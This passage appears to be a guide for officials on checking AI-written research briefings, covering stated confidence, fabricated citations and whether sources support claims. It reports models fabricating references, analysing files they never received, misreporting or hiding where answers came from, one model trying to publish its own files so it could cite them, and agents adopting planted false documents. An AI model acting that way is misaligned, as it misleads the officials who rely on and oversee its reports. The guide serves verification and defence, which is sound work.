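Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent model at the time, came last at 0.367.

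The Brier score also rewards getting answers right, which makes the best models look better at judging their own answers than they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, it would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by only 0.04. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, which gives 0.208 by the same calculation. Varying the stated confidence improved the volunteer's score by about 0.10, so the volunteer was much better than Gemini at telling right answers from wrong ones.

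Calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination, which is the ability to separate correct claims from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can achieve perfect calibration by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. If a model gets 80 claims out of 100 right and marks every claim "80%", the label is accurate but doesn't help a reviewer find the 20 errors.

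A model's stated confidence tends to be least reliable where a reviewer needs it most. In one test in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. The gap varied by task, and the worst failures came when a model expressed high confidence even though its word probabilities were widely spread, a sign of uncertainty.

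*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) found the same problem in questions on Saudi and European data protection law. The models fabricated 90 citations, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Accepting everything stated at 0.8 or higher would have let through 91% of these fabrications. Stated confidence averaged 0.95 for correct answers and 0.84 for incorrect ones, and the two groups overlapped so much that no cutoff could remove the fabrications without also rejecting most of the correct answers.

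Research on models' internal workings suggests why. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models carry a well-calibrated internal signal of whether an answer is right, but the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflated confidence to a small group of components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Changing only ten of them greatly improved calibration. An official can't make that change in a commercial model, and asking "Are you sure?" only produces another stated level of confidence.

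A department can find out whether a model's confidence numbers are useful by collecting them during its in-house test and comparing the error rates of high-confidence and low-confidence claims. If the low-confidence claims are clearly wrong more often, reviewers can check those first, but they should still check the rest.

### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

Human analysts also express confidence without explaining it. The National Intelligence University (NIU) cites the flawed American estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which preceded the war. In 2004 Congress ordered reviews of whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty. The intelligence agencies adopted common standards in 2007. They last revised and approved them in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*.

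ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, is the main text. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The directive distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that an event occurs, and analysts must express it with one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
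|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Confidence in a judgement depends on its basis, including the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic and the analyst's understanding of the subject. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. An analyst who thinks a coup is likely because one untested informant said so should have low confidence in that judgement. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

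When a model writes "85% confident", a reader can't tell whether it means that the event has an 85% chance of happening or that the evidence is strong. The figure also comes without the explanation that the directive requires. It is safer to ask the model for the information a confidence level depends on, such as the number of independent sources, their age and the gaps between them. A person can then check it and assign the level.

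The directive also requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, and refers them to ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* for the form these descriptions should take. They must separate information from their assumptions and judgements, assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change their view. The rewritten flood request includes much of this.

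A model can imitate the format without doing the analysis. A US Air Force intelligence unit lists verifying a model's compliance with the directive as an open research question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. The unit notes that a model may give different outputs for identical inputs and invent its sources, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did this.

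### Presenting the finding

Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, asked the Alan Turing Institute how to present such material to senior officials. The institute's report, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), draws on interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and other government staff. It also draws on an exercise in which 16 senior officials used fictitious results from an AI classification system to respond to an invented election security crisis.

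The officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine their causes. By that standard, they should accept a model's count of flood plans more readily than its explanation of why some are missing. They were also readier to trust AI's results when sources that didn't depend on AI supported them.

Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered report, with a main text that readers without technical knowledge can understand and details of the system's performance and limitations available on request. They also say the body that produces the assessment is responsible for evaluating the AI's accuracy and error rates. But a minister won't request a caveat without knowing it exists, so any limitation that could change the decision belongs in the main text.

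The study is better evidence of what officials want than of what helps them decide well. It did not measure the quality of their decisions, and the participants knew researchers were watching them. The exercise also used a classifier, which sorts items into categories, rather than a model that writes fluent explanations.

Hughes and colleagues draw on the Butler Review, the 2004 British inquiry into intelligence on Iraq, for the principle that an assessment should separate confirmed facts, interpretation and speculation. When a model has done part of the work, the report also needs to show which statements a person vouches for. The finding below applies this to the flood case, using invented evidence. Its likelihood and confidence level are in separate sentences, and the list of searches would go in an annex.

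| Kind of statement | Text of the finding |
|---|---|
| Sourced fact | Of 60 municipalities, 18 have an approved flood plan (survey, p. 4). Of the 42 without one, 33 have no full-time emergency planner, compared with 4 of the 18 that have a plan (ministry staffing list, March 2026). |
| Model inference | A shortage of staff may be delaying the plans. No source states this. The model inferred it by comparing the survey with the staffing list. |
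| Not found | Searches in Estonian and English found no study of why plans are missing, and no evidence for or against lack of money as the cause. |
| Human judgement | Staff shortages are likely to be one of the main causes. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests on one comparison and nobody has asked the municipalities. We would change it if most of the 42 named a different obstacle. Responsible analyst: M. Kask. |

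## Checking that cited sources exist

The first check on a finished draft is whether the sources it cites exist. It comes first because a claim can't be compared with a nonexistent source, and because a program can do much of the work and a person without special knowledge of the subject can do the rest.

### Kinds of faulty reference

References go wrong in four main ways:

| Fault | What a search finds | What to do |
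|---|---|---|
| The work is wholly invented | No work with this title, by these authors or in this issue of the journal | Remove the reference and reconsider every claim that rests on it |
| A real work appears with an altered title or authors | A similar work with different details | Correct the details, then read the work |
| The link is dead, but the page once existed | An archived copy | Cite the archived copy |
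| The address never existed | No page and no archived copy | Search for the source by its title |

A model can attach an invented address to a real report, so a bad address alone doesn't show that the source is invented.

References that alter a real work are the hardest to spot. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, gives an example with a real title and the right conference, but all four authors are wrong and no paper in the proceedings starts on the page given. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls such references chimeric, because each part is plausible but together they describe a publication that doesn't exist. One of İlter's examples has a real paper's identifier, but the authors are invented and "with GPT-4" has been added to the title. Someone who only clicks the link will find a real paper and may conclude that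 the reference is sound.

GPTZero uses the term "vibe citing" for references that probably came from generative AI. Its criteria are errors that models often make and people rarely do:

- combining or paraphrasing parts of real sources
- inventing an author, title, address or journal
- adding or dropping authors, lengthening or shortening a title, or expanding an initial into a first name

Spelling mistakes, dead links and missing page numbers don't count as hallucinations, because people make those errors too. GPTZero gives the example of "Deep learning", a 2015 article in *Nature* by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. A citation that misspells the title as "Deep leaning" is only flawed, while one that credits the article to "Samuel LeCun Jackson" in "Science & Nature" is hallucinated.

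The criteria describe an error but can only suggest its cause. For example, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *GhostCite* that 16 conference papers cited one machine learning paper by the same wrong title. The title probably came from a website's citation button, which supplied it to anyone who clicked.

### Links that lead nowhere

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests the web addresses that models cite. The researchers took ten systems' answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English, and had three other models answer expert-written questions in 32 fields. The three models cited 168,021 addresses. The paper gives a total of 53,090 for the ten systems, but its counts for the individual systems add up to 23,269. The larger figure probably includes systems that the researchers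 left out of the analysis.

A program requested each page and, when a request failed, looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive held a copy from any date, Rao and colleagues classed the link as stale, meaning the page had existed and then disappeared. If it held none, they classed the address as hallucinated.

By this test, between 3.0% and 13.3% of each of the ten systems' addresses had never existed. Including stale links, between 5.4% and 18.5% failed to open. Among research agents' addresses, 10.7% had never existed, compared with 4.8% for search-augmented models, which run a search and then answer. But there were only two agents, and Google's, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounts for the whole gap. It supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses, and 13.3% of its addresses had never existed. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%,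 below the average for search-augmented models.

Citing more sources did not make the citations more reliable. Google's agent cited the most web addresses, 113 per question, and had the highest share of invented ones. Among the three models that answered the experts' questions, GPT-5.1 cited 46 addresses per question, of which 8.5% failed to open, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cited 11, of which 4.2% failed. Failure rates also varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare.

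The archive test can err in both directions. The Wayback Machine has never saved some real pages, so the test counts them as invented once they go offline. It has also saved some error pages and redirects, which can make an invented address look stale. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but counting real, unsaved pages as invented would make those rates too high.

Many websites also refuse requests from programs, so a reviewer who treats every error message as a dead link will reject many sound references. Rao and colleagues didn't count these refusals as failures. When they opened 383 of the refused addresses in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites.

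Most of the tested models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and the newest, GPT-5.1, came out in November 2025. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested later models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Between 94% and 100% of the links from the 11 leading models worked, but the researchers did not check whether the failed links had ever existed.

### Having the model repair its links

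Rao and colleagues also built a tool, urlhealth, that performs the archive test, and let three models use it while answering 435 of the experts' questions. The models could check their links, replace the bad ones and check again. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These figures count only confirmed failures. The tool could not classify 10 to 20% of the addresses, mostly because websites blocked it. In a sample of such addresses from the earlier test, 11% were dead. If the same share of unclassified addresses was dead after the repair, another 1 or 2% of all links were bad. The paper also classifies as probably invented 1.8% of the addresses GPT-5.1 proposed, though the model may have later replaced some of them.

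The repair failed with a weaker model, GPT-5-nano. It called the tool but did not act on the results, and proposed the rejected addresses again. After up to 14 rounds, its answers still contained 48 invented addresses, and 7.5% of its links did not work. An organisation that uses this method should have a separate program test the final list, because a record that the model ran the check doesn't prove that it removed the bad links.

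### Invented bibliographic entries

Many references in reports have no link, only authors, a title and a publication. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for lists of references in 40 fields of computer science. They searched for each title in scholarly databases and on the web, and counted a reference as invented if they found no title at least 90% similar. They counted half of the 331,809 references as invented. The rate ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for a small Tencent model, and was 51% for GPT-5.

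These rates are too high to apply to a normal draft, because each request was for 10, 20 or 30 references, and a model that knew only six had to invent the rest to fill the list. Switching on web search had no consistent effect, but Xu and colleagues did so through an intermediary that may not have activated the models' own search tools. Recent works deserve the most suspicion, since 99% of the references dated 2025 were invented, compared with 28% of those dated 2000.

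Search helps, but it still leaves many details wrong or missing. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with search the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for the full references. Of the resulting entries, 50.9% were correct in every detail. Most of the errors were omissions, and the models invented 1.8% of the details. The models got 92.7% of details right for famous papers and 65.0% for recent ones. When they revised their entries against publishers' records, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

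False references are also entering the published literature, where other writers and models can copy them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in four large collections of papers. It projected that the collections would gain about 147,000 invented references in 2025, counting only the rise above the rate of untraceable references before language models came into wide use. When journals published biology preprints that contained false references, 85% of those references remained in the journal version.

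A reviewer who searches for a title may find only other papers that cite it. Xu and colleagues describe an article that Google Scholar lists only because several papers cite it, but which does not appear in the journal's archive. To confirm a reference, the reviewer needs to find the work itself or a record from its publisher or a library.

### Mistakes by checking tools

Several free programs compare a reference list with scholarly databases. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five of them on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 faulty ones.

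False alarms often occur because a program misreads the document. İlter's study reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced, but İlter later discovered that the program had garbled references while extracting them from PDF files. A second audit, which used the authors' source files, found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 were chimeric. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of these, and İlter found the other seven by reading the entries.

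No single database covers every source, so a source's absence from one is weak evidence that it was invented. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gave GPT-5.1 access to three databases. The model caught 97% of the faulty references but also flagged 48% of the sound ones, because it tended to reject a reference as soon as one database had no match.

The best results came from a program that compared each entry with the databases and passed only those it couldn't decide on to a language model. Together they caught 99% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged about 4% of the sound ones. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they treat these figures as an upper limit on performance. Their main test also used English-language machine learning papers, which databases cover much better than ministry reports or local news.

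### The procedure

The reviewer should start from the word-processor file or the reference manager, not a PDF, and take each reference through three steps.

1. **Open the link or identifier.** Many articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the publisher's page. If a website refuses the program, a person opens the page in an ordinary browser. If the page is gone, look for it in the web archive.
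2. **Match the details.** Compare the title, all the authors, the date and the publication with the page itself or with a catalogue. Crossref and OpenAlex cover scholarly work, while a government report may appear only in a library catalogue or on the ministry's site. Try more than one before recording that a source is missing, and never count a failed search as a missing source.
3. **Send the rest to a person.** The person searches for the exact title, looks through the journal's contents for that issue, and if necessary asks the supposed author or publisher.

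Suppose the invented Estonian flood briefing has grown into a report with 60 references, 54 of which have a link or a DOI. A program opens 45 of these. Five websites refuse the program, but a member of staff opens all five pages in a browser. The remaining four pages are missing, and the web archive has copies of two. The reviewer can now see 52 sources, and the details of 48 match the report. Of the six references without a link, catalogues confirm four. That settles 52 of the 60 references and leaves eight for a person:

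| Problem | What the person finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The year differs from the catalogue | A typing error | Year corrected |
| The DOI and title are right, but the authors are wrong | The real paper | Authors corrected |
| The DOI leads to a different article | No such title in that issue of the journal | Reference removed |
| The link leads to a ministry's home page | The report, elsewhere on the site | Link corrected |
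| The page is missing and has no archived copy | The same document on the agency's new website | Link corrected |
| Another page is missing and has no archived copy | No trace of the document, and the supposed publisher has never heard of it | Reference removed |
| No catalogue lists a municipal report from 1998 | A printed copy in the national library | Reference kept |
| No catalogue lists the article by Tamm and Lepik | No such article in the *Baltic Journal of Civil Protection* | Reference removed |

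The report keeps 57 references. Every claim that relied on the other three needs new evidence or has to be removed. Asking a model to find a replacement source for a finished sentence is risky, because it asks the model to support a conclusion that is already set.

Three invented references are also a reason to recheck the other entries, especially their lists of authors, because fabrications can cluster. In İlter's audit, 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers. But a paper without a cluster may still have a bad reference, since nearly nine in ten of the affected papers in Xu and colleagues' audit had only one.

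An automatic checker would have made more work here. Of the 60 references, three were invented and three had wrong details. At the rates Badalova and Mayr measured, RefChecker would probably catch all six but also flag about 27 of the 54 sound references. HalluCiteChecker would flag about 15 sound references and miss two or three faulty ones. For a single important report, it is reasonable to check 27 false alarms if it means catching every faulty reference. A department that screens hundreds of reports may not have the staff to do this, and could reasonably prefer a tool that flags fewer references.

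### What an existing source doesn't prove

A reference can pass all three steps even if the source doesn't support the claim. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, at least 94% of the leading models' links worked, but the cited pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. For example, the Estonian briefing credited the flood survey with finding that lack of money was the main obstacle. The survey exists, its link works and its title is correct, so the reference would have passed.

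## Checking that the sources support the claims

After confirming that the sources exist, a reviewer checks whether they support the claims. This takes longer because someone has to read them. It also can't catch every error, since a research agent can misunderstand the request or overlook its best document and still cite every sentence correctly.

### How errors enter a report

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sorts a research agent's errors into four types, according to where in the research they occur.

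An agent can misread the request while planning. It may drop a restriction, so that a question about municipalities without an approved flood plan produces a report on municipalities in general, or it may answer a different question altogether. Checking the sources may not reveal the error, because every sentence in the report can still be true and well sourced.

An agent can also neglect evidence it has already found. Suppose it retrieves 40 documents on Estonian flood planning, including the ministry's staffing list, but writes the report only from news articles. The citations will be accurate, but the reader won't learn that most municipalities without a plan also lack a full-time emergency planner.

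When the agent summarises, it can make claims that the documents it cites don't support. Zhan and colleagues call such a claim misattributed if another retrieved document supports it, and fabricated if none does. In the invented briefing, the claim that the survey found lack of money to be the main obstacle is fabricated by this definition, even though the survey exists. A true statement that the model remembered from training would also count as fabricated if no retrieved document supported it.

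Later steps can also build on an earlier error. An agent that has wrongly recorded lack of money as the cause may then search for grant schemes. It will find real ones, and its recommendation will have a sound source for everything except the premise that lack of money is the cause.

### Results on tasks chosen to provoke failure

Zhan and colleagues measured these errors in six research agents with DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 tasks chosen because agents tend to fail on them. To select 75 of the tasks, they ran two open-source agents on 322 tasks from three existing benchmarks and kept the 25 from each benchmark on which those agents hallucinated most. The other 25 are unanswerable questions, which they made by changing a detail in solvable ones. The results show how agents fail under difficult conditions, but they don't estimate the error rate in an ordinary briefing.

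| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglected evidence (0 to 1) | Restrictions in the request that it ignored | Steps built on an earlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | Not visible | Not visible |
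| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 0.9% |

The percentages of claims cover the agents' intermediate notes as well as their final reports. For four of the six agents, fabricated and misattributed claims together made up 22 or 23% of the total, in different proportions. OpenAI's agent misattributed the fewest claims but fabricated more than any agent except Grok, so ranking the agents by either column alone would mislead a buyer.

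The score for neglected evidence needs some explanation. Zhan and colleagues grouped the retrieved passages by content and ranked the groups by their relevance to the request. Each group that the agent ignored added a penalty:

> penalty = number of passages in the group × number of lower-ranked groups that the agent used ÷ the group's rank

If an agent ignores a top-ranked group of three passages but uses ten less relevant groups, the penalty is 3 × 10 ÷ 1, or 30. If it ignores a tenth-ranked group of three but uses one less relevant group, the penalty is 3 × 1 ÷ 10, or 0.3. The final score is the sum of these penalties divided by an estimate of the worst possible sum. Salesforce's low score may only reflect a narrower search, which gave the agent less to overlook.

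The agents relied most on what they found early. As a run went on, they used fewer of the passages they retrieved, and this tended to happen even when the new documents were more relevant. They also tended to overlook information that few documents contained. Among the most relevant groups of passages, they ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. An agent can therefore overlook a ministry's only table of figures and rely on ten news articles that repeat one another.

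Steps that built on earlier errors were rare, but the errors that led to others often came early. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of these initial errors occurred in the first third of the run. A reviewer who has the log but is short on time should start with the first few searches and notes.

Half of the 100 tasks either had a short answer or had no answer. The researchers ran each of these twice and counted it as correct if either run succeeded. Gemini found 12% of the answers that existed, but never recognised that a question had no answer. Salesforce correctly reported no answer for 80% of the unanswerable questions, but found none of the answers that existed. An agent's report that it found no answer is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

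### Files the model never read

Sometimes the agent hasn't read the document at all. An upload may fail, a scanned PDF may contain no readable text, the software may cut a long file short, or a link may lead to a login page. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay written by Claude and published by Hetzscholdt (2026), lists these causes and explains that the model often receives no error message and can guess the contents from the request, the file name and its training.

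Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes an analysis of nearly 11,700 answers from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to medical questions about an image that nobody had attached. The models declined to answer in 82% of cases because there was no image, and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%.

Anthropic tests its models with 500 prompts that refer to a missing attachment or contain an unfilled placeholder, and 500 that require a tool the model doesn't have. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview invented nothing in 84.8% of its answers on one of these sets.

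Newer models do this less often. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the term "input hallucination" for misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or the user's earlier messages. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models. Anthropic warns that such scores depend on the chosen scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in everyday work.

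The same document shows how often models' final reports contradicted their work during training. This happened in 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Opus 4.6 on the same kinds of task. The classifier that detected these contradictions flagged only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

A model may also leave out where its answer came from. In a small test, Anthropic gave its models coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the solution without telling the user. Coding differs from writing a briefing, but the result is a reason to check a model's own account of its sources.

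A convincing analysis of a file doesn't show that the model read it. The Decoder describes an experiment in which researchers removed the images from benchmark questions. GPT-5.1 answered as though it could see the images, and did at least as well as when the researchers told it the images were missing and asked it to guess. A model can infer a lot about an answer from the wording of the question, and a lot about a policy document from its title.

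In *An Epistemic Failure* (Tow, 2026), a website owner describes asking ChatGPT to examine 187 documents he had published on his site. ChatGPT reported it could not reach some of the pages and attributed this to blocked crawlers and server restrictions, although he could open them himself. It then gave him advice, with footnotes, on documents it had never opened.

Before relying on a model's analysis of an uploaded file, the official can ask it for three exact quotations, one each from the beginning, middle and end, and search for them in the original. A model that received only the first 20 pages of a longer file could not quote the end, except by luck or from its training data. The check takes a few minutes and shows whether the text reached the model, but not whether the model used it properly.

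### Sources that are themselves wrong

A claim can match its source and still be false. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often research agents adopt a false conclusion from a document that looks credible. The researchers used 100 research tasks, each with one false conclusion, and placed documents supporting that conclusion in the collection the agent searched. Two open-source agents, each running on three models, wrote the reports. The researchers counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed it, not if it merely mentioned or rejected it.

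No report adopted the false conclusion without the misleading documents, but an average of 54.7% did when the collection included one. Adding more made little difference, and the average peaked at 61.0% with three. The document's position in the search results also had little effect.

The agents were more likely to adopt the conclusion if the documents looked authoritative. When given three documents in the style of academic papers from prestigious institutions, they adopted it in 61.0% of reports, compared with 46.2% when the institutions were obscure and 37.5% when the documents looked like social media posts.

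The timing of the documents mattered most. When they were available from the start of the research, 40.5% of reports adopted the conclusion, compared with 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote the report, possibly because the agent could no longer look for contrary evidence. An official who adds a document to an almost finished briefing creates a similar situation, and should check that document with particular care.

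Google's Gemini Deep Research had the same weakness, although it could also search the web. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports after receiving one misleading document and in 54% after receiving three. When the three documents came from obscure institutions, the rate was only 8%.

These experiments show that a model's ability to recognise a false document doesn't always stop it from adopting the document's conclusion. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models had all identified as misleading when asked to verify them. The open-source agents ran on three of those five models, and they still adopted the false conclusions while doing research. The experiments don't show how often an agent would meet such a document in ordinary work.

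Two defences helped, but not reliably. One was an instruction to treat everything retrieved as unverified until corroborated, to support the main conclusions with primary or independent sources, and to qualify or omit claims that had only weak evidence. The other was a second agent that checked and revised the finished report claim by claim. The researchers tested both on one of the open-source agents:

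| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Second agent checks the report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

For one model, the two defences worked worse together than either did alone. The checking agent searched the same collection as the first agent, so it could find the misleading document again and accept it as confirmation. A human reviewer can make the same mistake by checking a claim only against the sources the agent supplied.

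When the decision depends on a claim, the reviewer has to find out who published the source, what evidence it gives, and whether anyone else reached the same finding independently. Ten articles that all cite one press release count as one source. The agent may even have written the source itself. *OpenAI shares new cases of 'concerning behaviour' in its AI* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a model under test tried to put its own files online so that it could cite them.

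### Checking claim by claim

The reviewer needs the draft, the full text of its sources and, if possible, the agent's log.

1. **Split the text into atomic claims.** Each claim should make sense without the surrounding text and keep its conditions. "They have no plan" becomes "42 of the 60 surveyed municipalities have no approved flood plan".
2. **Find the passage for each claim.** Read the source itself, not the search snippet or the model's summary, and record the page. If the cited source has no such passage, look through the other documents in the log, because the agent may have cited the wrong one.
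3. **Label the claim.** It is supported if the passage establishes all of it, partly supported if the passage establishes only a weaker or narrower version, and unsupported if there is no passage or the passage contradicts it.
4. **Recompute every figure.** Go back to the original numbers and repeat the calculation. Check the year, the unit and the group that the figure describes.

A correctly copied figure can still come from the wrong document. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the AI company Seekr asked two models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. The models answered 95.0% and 92.5% correctly when given only the correct statement, but their accuracy fell when they also received similar statements from other years. Both models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, are old, but checking the year beside each figure takes little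 effort.

Suppose the Estonian briefing now contains this paragraph:

> In the survey, 18 of 60 municipalities have an approved flood plan, so 75% are unprepared for a flood. Municipalities without a full-time emergency planner are 3.5 times as likely to have no plan (staffing list, March 2026). The ministry now offers every municipality up to €40,000 to write a plan, and most have applied (grant notice, May 2026).

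The paragraph contains six atomic claims:

| Claim | What the reviewer finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of the 60 surveyed municipalities have an approved plan | The same figures on page 4 of the survey | Supported |
| 75% have no approved plan | 42 of 60 is 70% | Unsupported |
| Municipalities without an approved plan are unprepared for a flood | The survey asked about plans, not about equipment, training or other preparations | Unsupported |
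| Municipalities without a full-time planner are 3.5 times as likely to have no plan | They are more likely to have none, but the correct ratio is 2.3 | Partly supported |
| The ministry offers every municipality up to €40,000 | The offer is limited to municipalities with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants | Partly supported |
| Most municipalities have applied | The notice announces the scheme and gives no number of applications | Unsupported |

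The ratio of 3.5 is the hardest error to spot because it comes from correct numbers. Of the 42 municipalities without a plan, 33 (79%) have no full-time planner, compared with 4 of the 18 (22%) that have a plan. Dividing 79 by 22 gives about 3.5, so municipalities without a plan are about 3.5 times as likely to have no full-time planner. But the sentence is about how much more often a plan is missing in municipalities without a full-time planner, which is a different ratio.

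To check that, the reviewer has to regroup the municipalities by whether they have a planner. Of the 37 without a planner, 33 (89%) have no plan. Of the 23 with a planner, 9 (39%) have no plan. The first rate is about 2.3 times the second.

The corrected paragraph is less dramatic:

> In the survey, 42 of 60 municipalities (70%) have no approved flood plan. Of the 37 without a full-time emergency planner, 33 have no plan, compared with 9 of the 23 with a planner. The ministry offers municipalities with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants up to €40,000 to write a plan.

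This procedure finds unfaithful claims, but not misread requests or neglected evidence. To find misread requests, the reviewer can list every restriction in the request, such as the country, the period and the kind of plan, and mark where the report deals with each. To find neglected evidence, the reviewer can look through the documents that the agent opened but didn't cite, starting with official data and anything that appears in only one place. If there is no log of the documents the agent opened, the reviewer has to run a few independent searches instead.

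If a reviewer needs three minutes to find and read the passage behind each claim, checking 200 claims would take ten hours. Two annotators who audited research records for Zhan and colleagues spent only 10 to 20 seconds on each item, or 33 to 67 minutes per 200, but they were specialists who had already read the whole record. Asking the agent to quote the passage behind each claim saves much of the reviewer's time, though the reviewer must still find the quotation in the source and read the text around it.

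### The limits of automatic verifiers

A verifier can do a first round of checking. The one that Zhan and colleagues built divides the sources into blocks of 15 sentences and selects up to five blocks that seem most relevant to a claim. A small model then judges whether any of these blocks supports the claim. If it is more than 99% confident that one does, the verifier accepts that judgment. Otherwise, a large language model decides whether the claim is supported.

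This verifier correctly judged 95.2% of the claims in FEVER, a set of statements to check against Wikipedia, and 87.3% in SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims. The claims in a policy report with conditions, comparisons and technical terms are probably more like those in SciFact-Open.

A verifier with 87% accuracy can still flag more supported claims than unsupported ones. Suppose a report makes 200 claims, 20 of them unsupported, and the verifier is right 87% of the time on both kinds. It will flag about 17 of the unsupported claims and miss about three. It will also wrongly flag 13% of the 180 supported claims, or about 23.

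The result depends on how many claims are unsupported to begin with. The best model that Onweller and colleagues tested had support for 77% of its claims. At that rate, 46 of 200 claims would be unsupported.

| Unsupported claims among 200 | Verifier's accuracy | Claims flagged | Real errors among them | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87% | 41 | 17 | 3 |
| 20 | 95% | 28 | 19 | 1 |
| 46 | 87% | 60 | 40 | 6 |
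| 46 | 95% | 51 | 44 | 2 |

The verifier is still useful. In the first row, the reviewer has 41 claims to read instead of 200, and under 2% of the claims that passed are unsupported, compared with 10% in the original report. But the verifier can't identify which claims matter. One of the three errors it missed could be the figure the minister's decision depends on, so a person should check every claim of that kind, whether or not the verifier flagged it. A second model can recheck the rest, but it helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

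A verifier that only compares claims with sources can't detect when the report omits relevant evidence. It may also reject a sound claim because the blocks it selected didn't include the relevant passage, or because the evidence is split between two documents. For example, the claim about planners and flood plans needs evidence from both the survey and the staffing list.

The verifier's instructions also matter. Zhan and colleagues told the large model to accept a claim in ambiguous cases, which suits researchers who want to avoid exaggerating how much models hallucinate. A department checking a casualty figure would want the model to reject the claim in such cases, even though this would cause more false alarms.

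Verifiers also need testing before anyone relies on them. When the two annotators first audited the whole evaluation system, including the software that split the text into claims, they found discrepancies in 71% of the items they reviewed. After the researchers revised the instructions, the share fell to 46% in the second round and about 4% in the third. The researchers appear to have used the same 20 research records each time, so the system may do worse on new material.

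A department can run a smaller test on its own reports. Staff take 100 claims they have already confirmed by hand and alter 50 of them by changing a year, removing a condition or turning a correlation into a cause. They then count how many of the altered claims the verifier catches and how many of the untouched ones it flags. The resulting rates can replace the assumed 87% in the calculation above, and the results for each kind of alteration show which errors a person still has to look for.

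## Judging whether agreement between models is evidence

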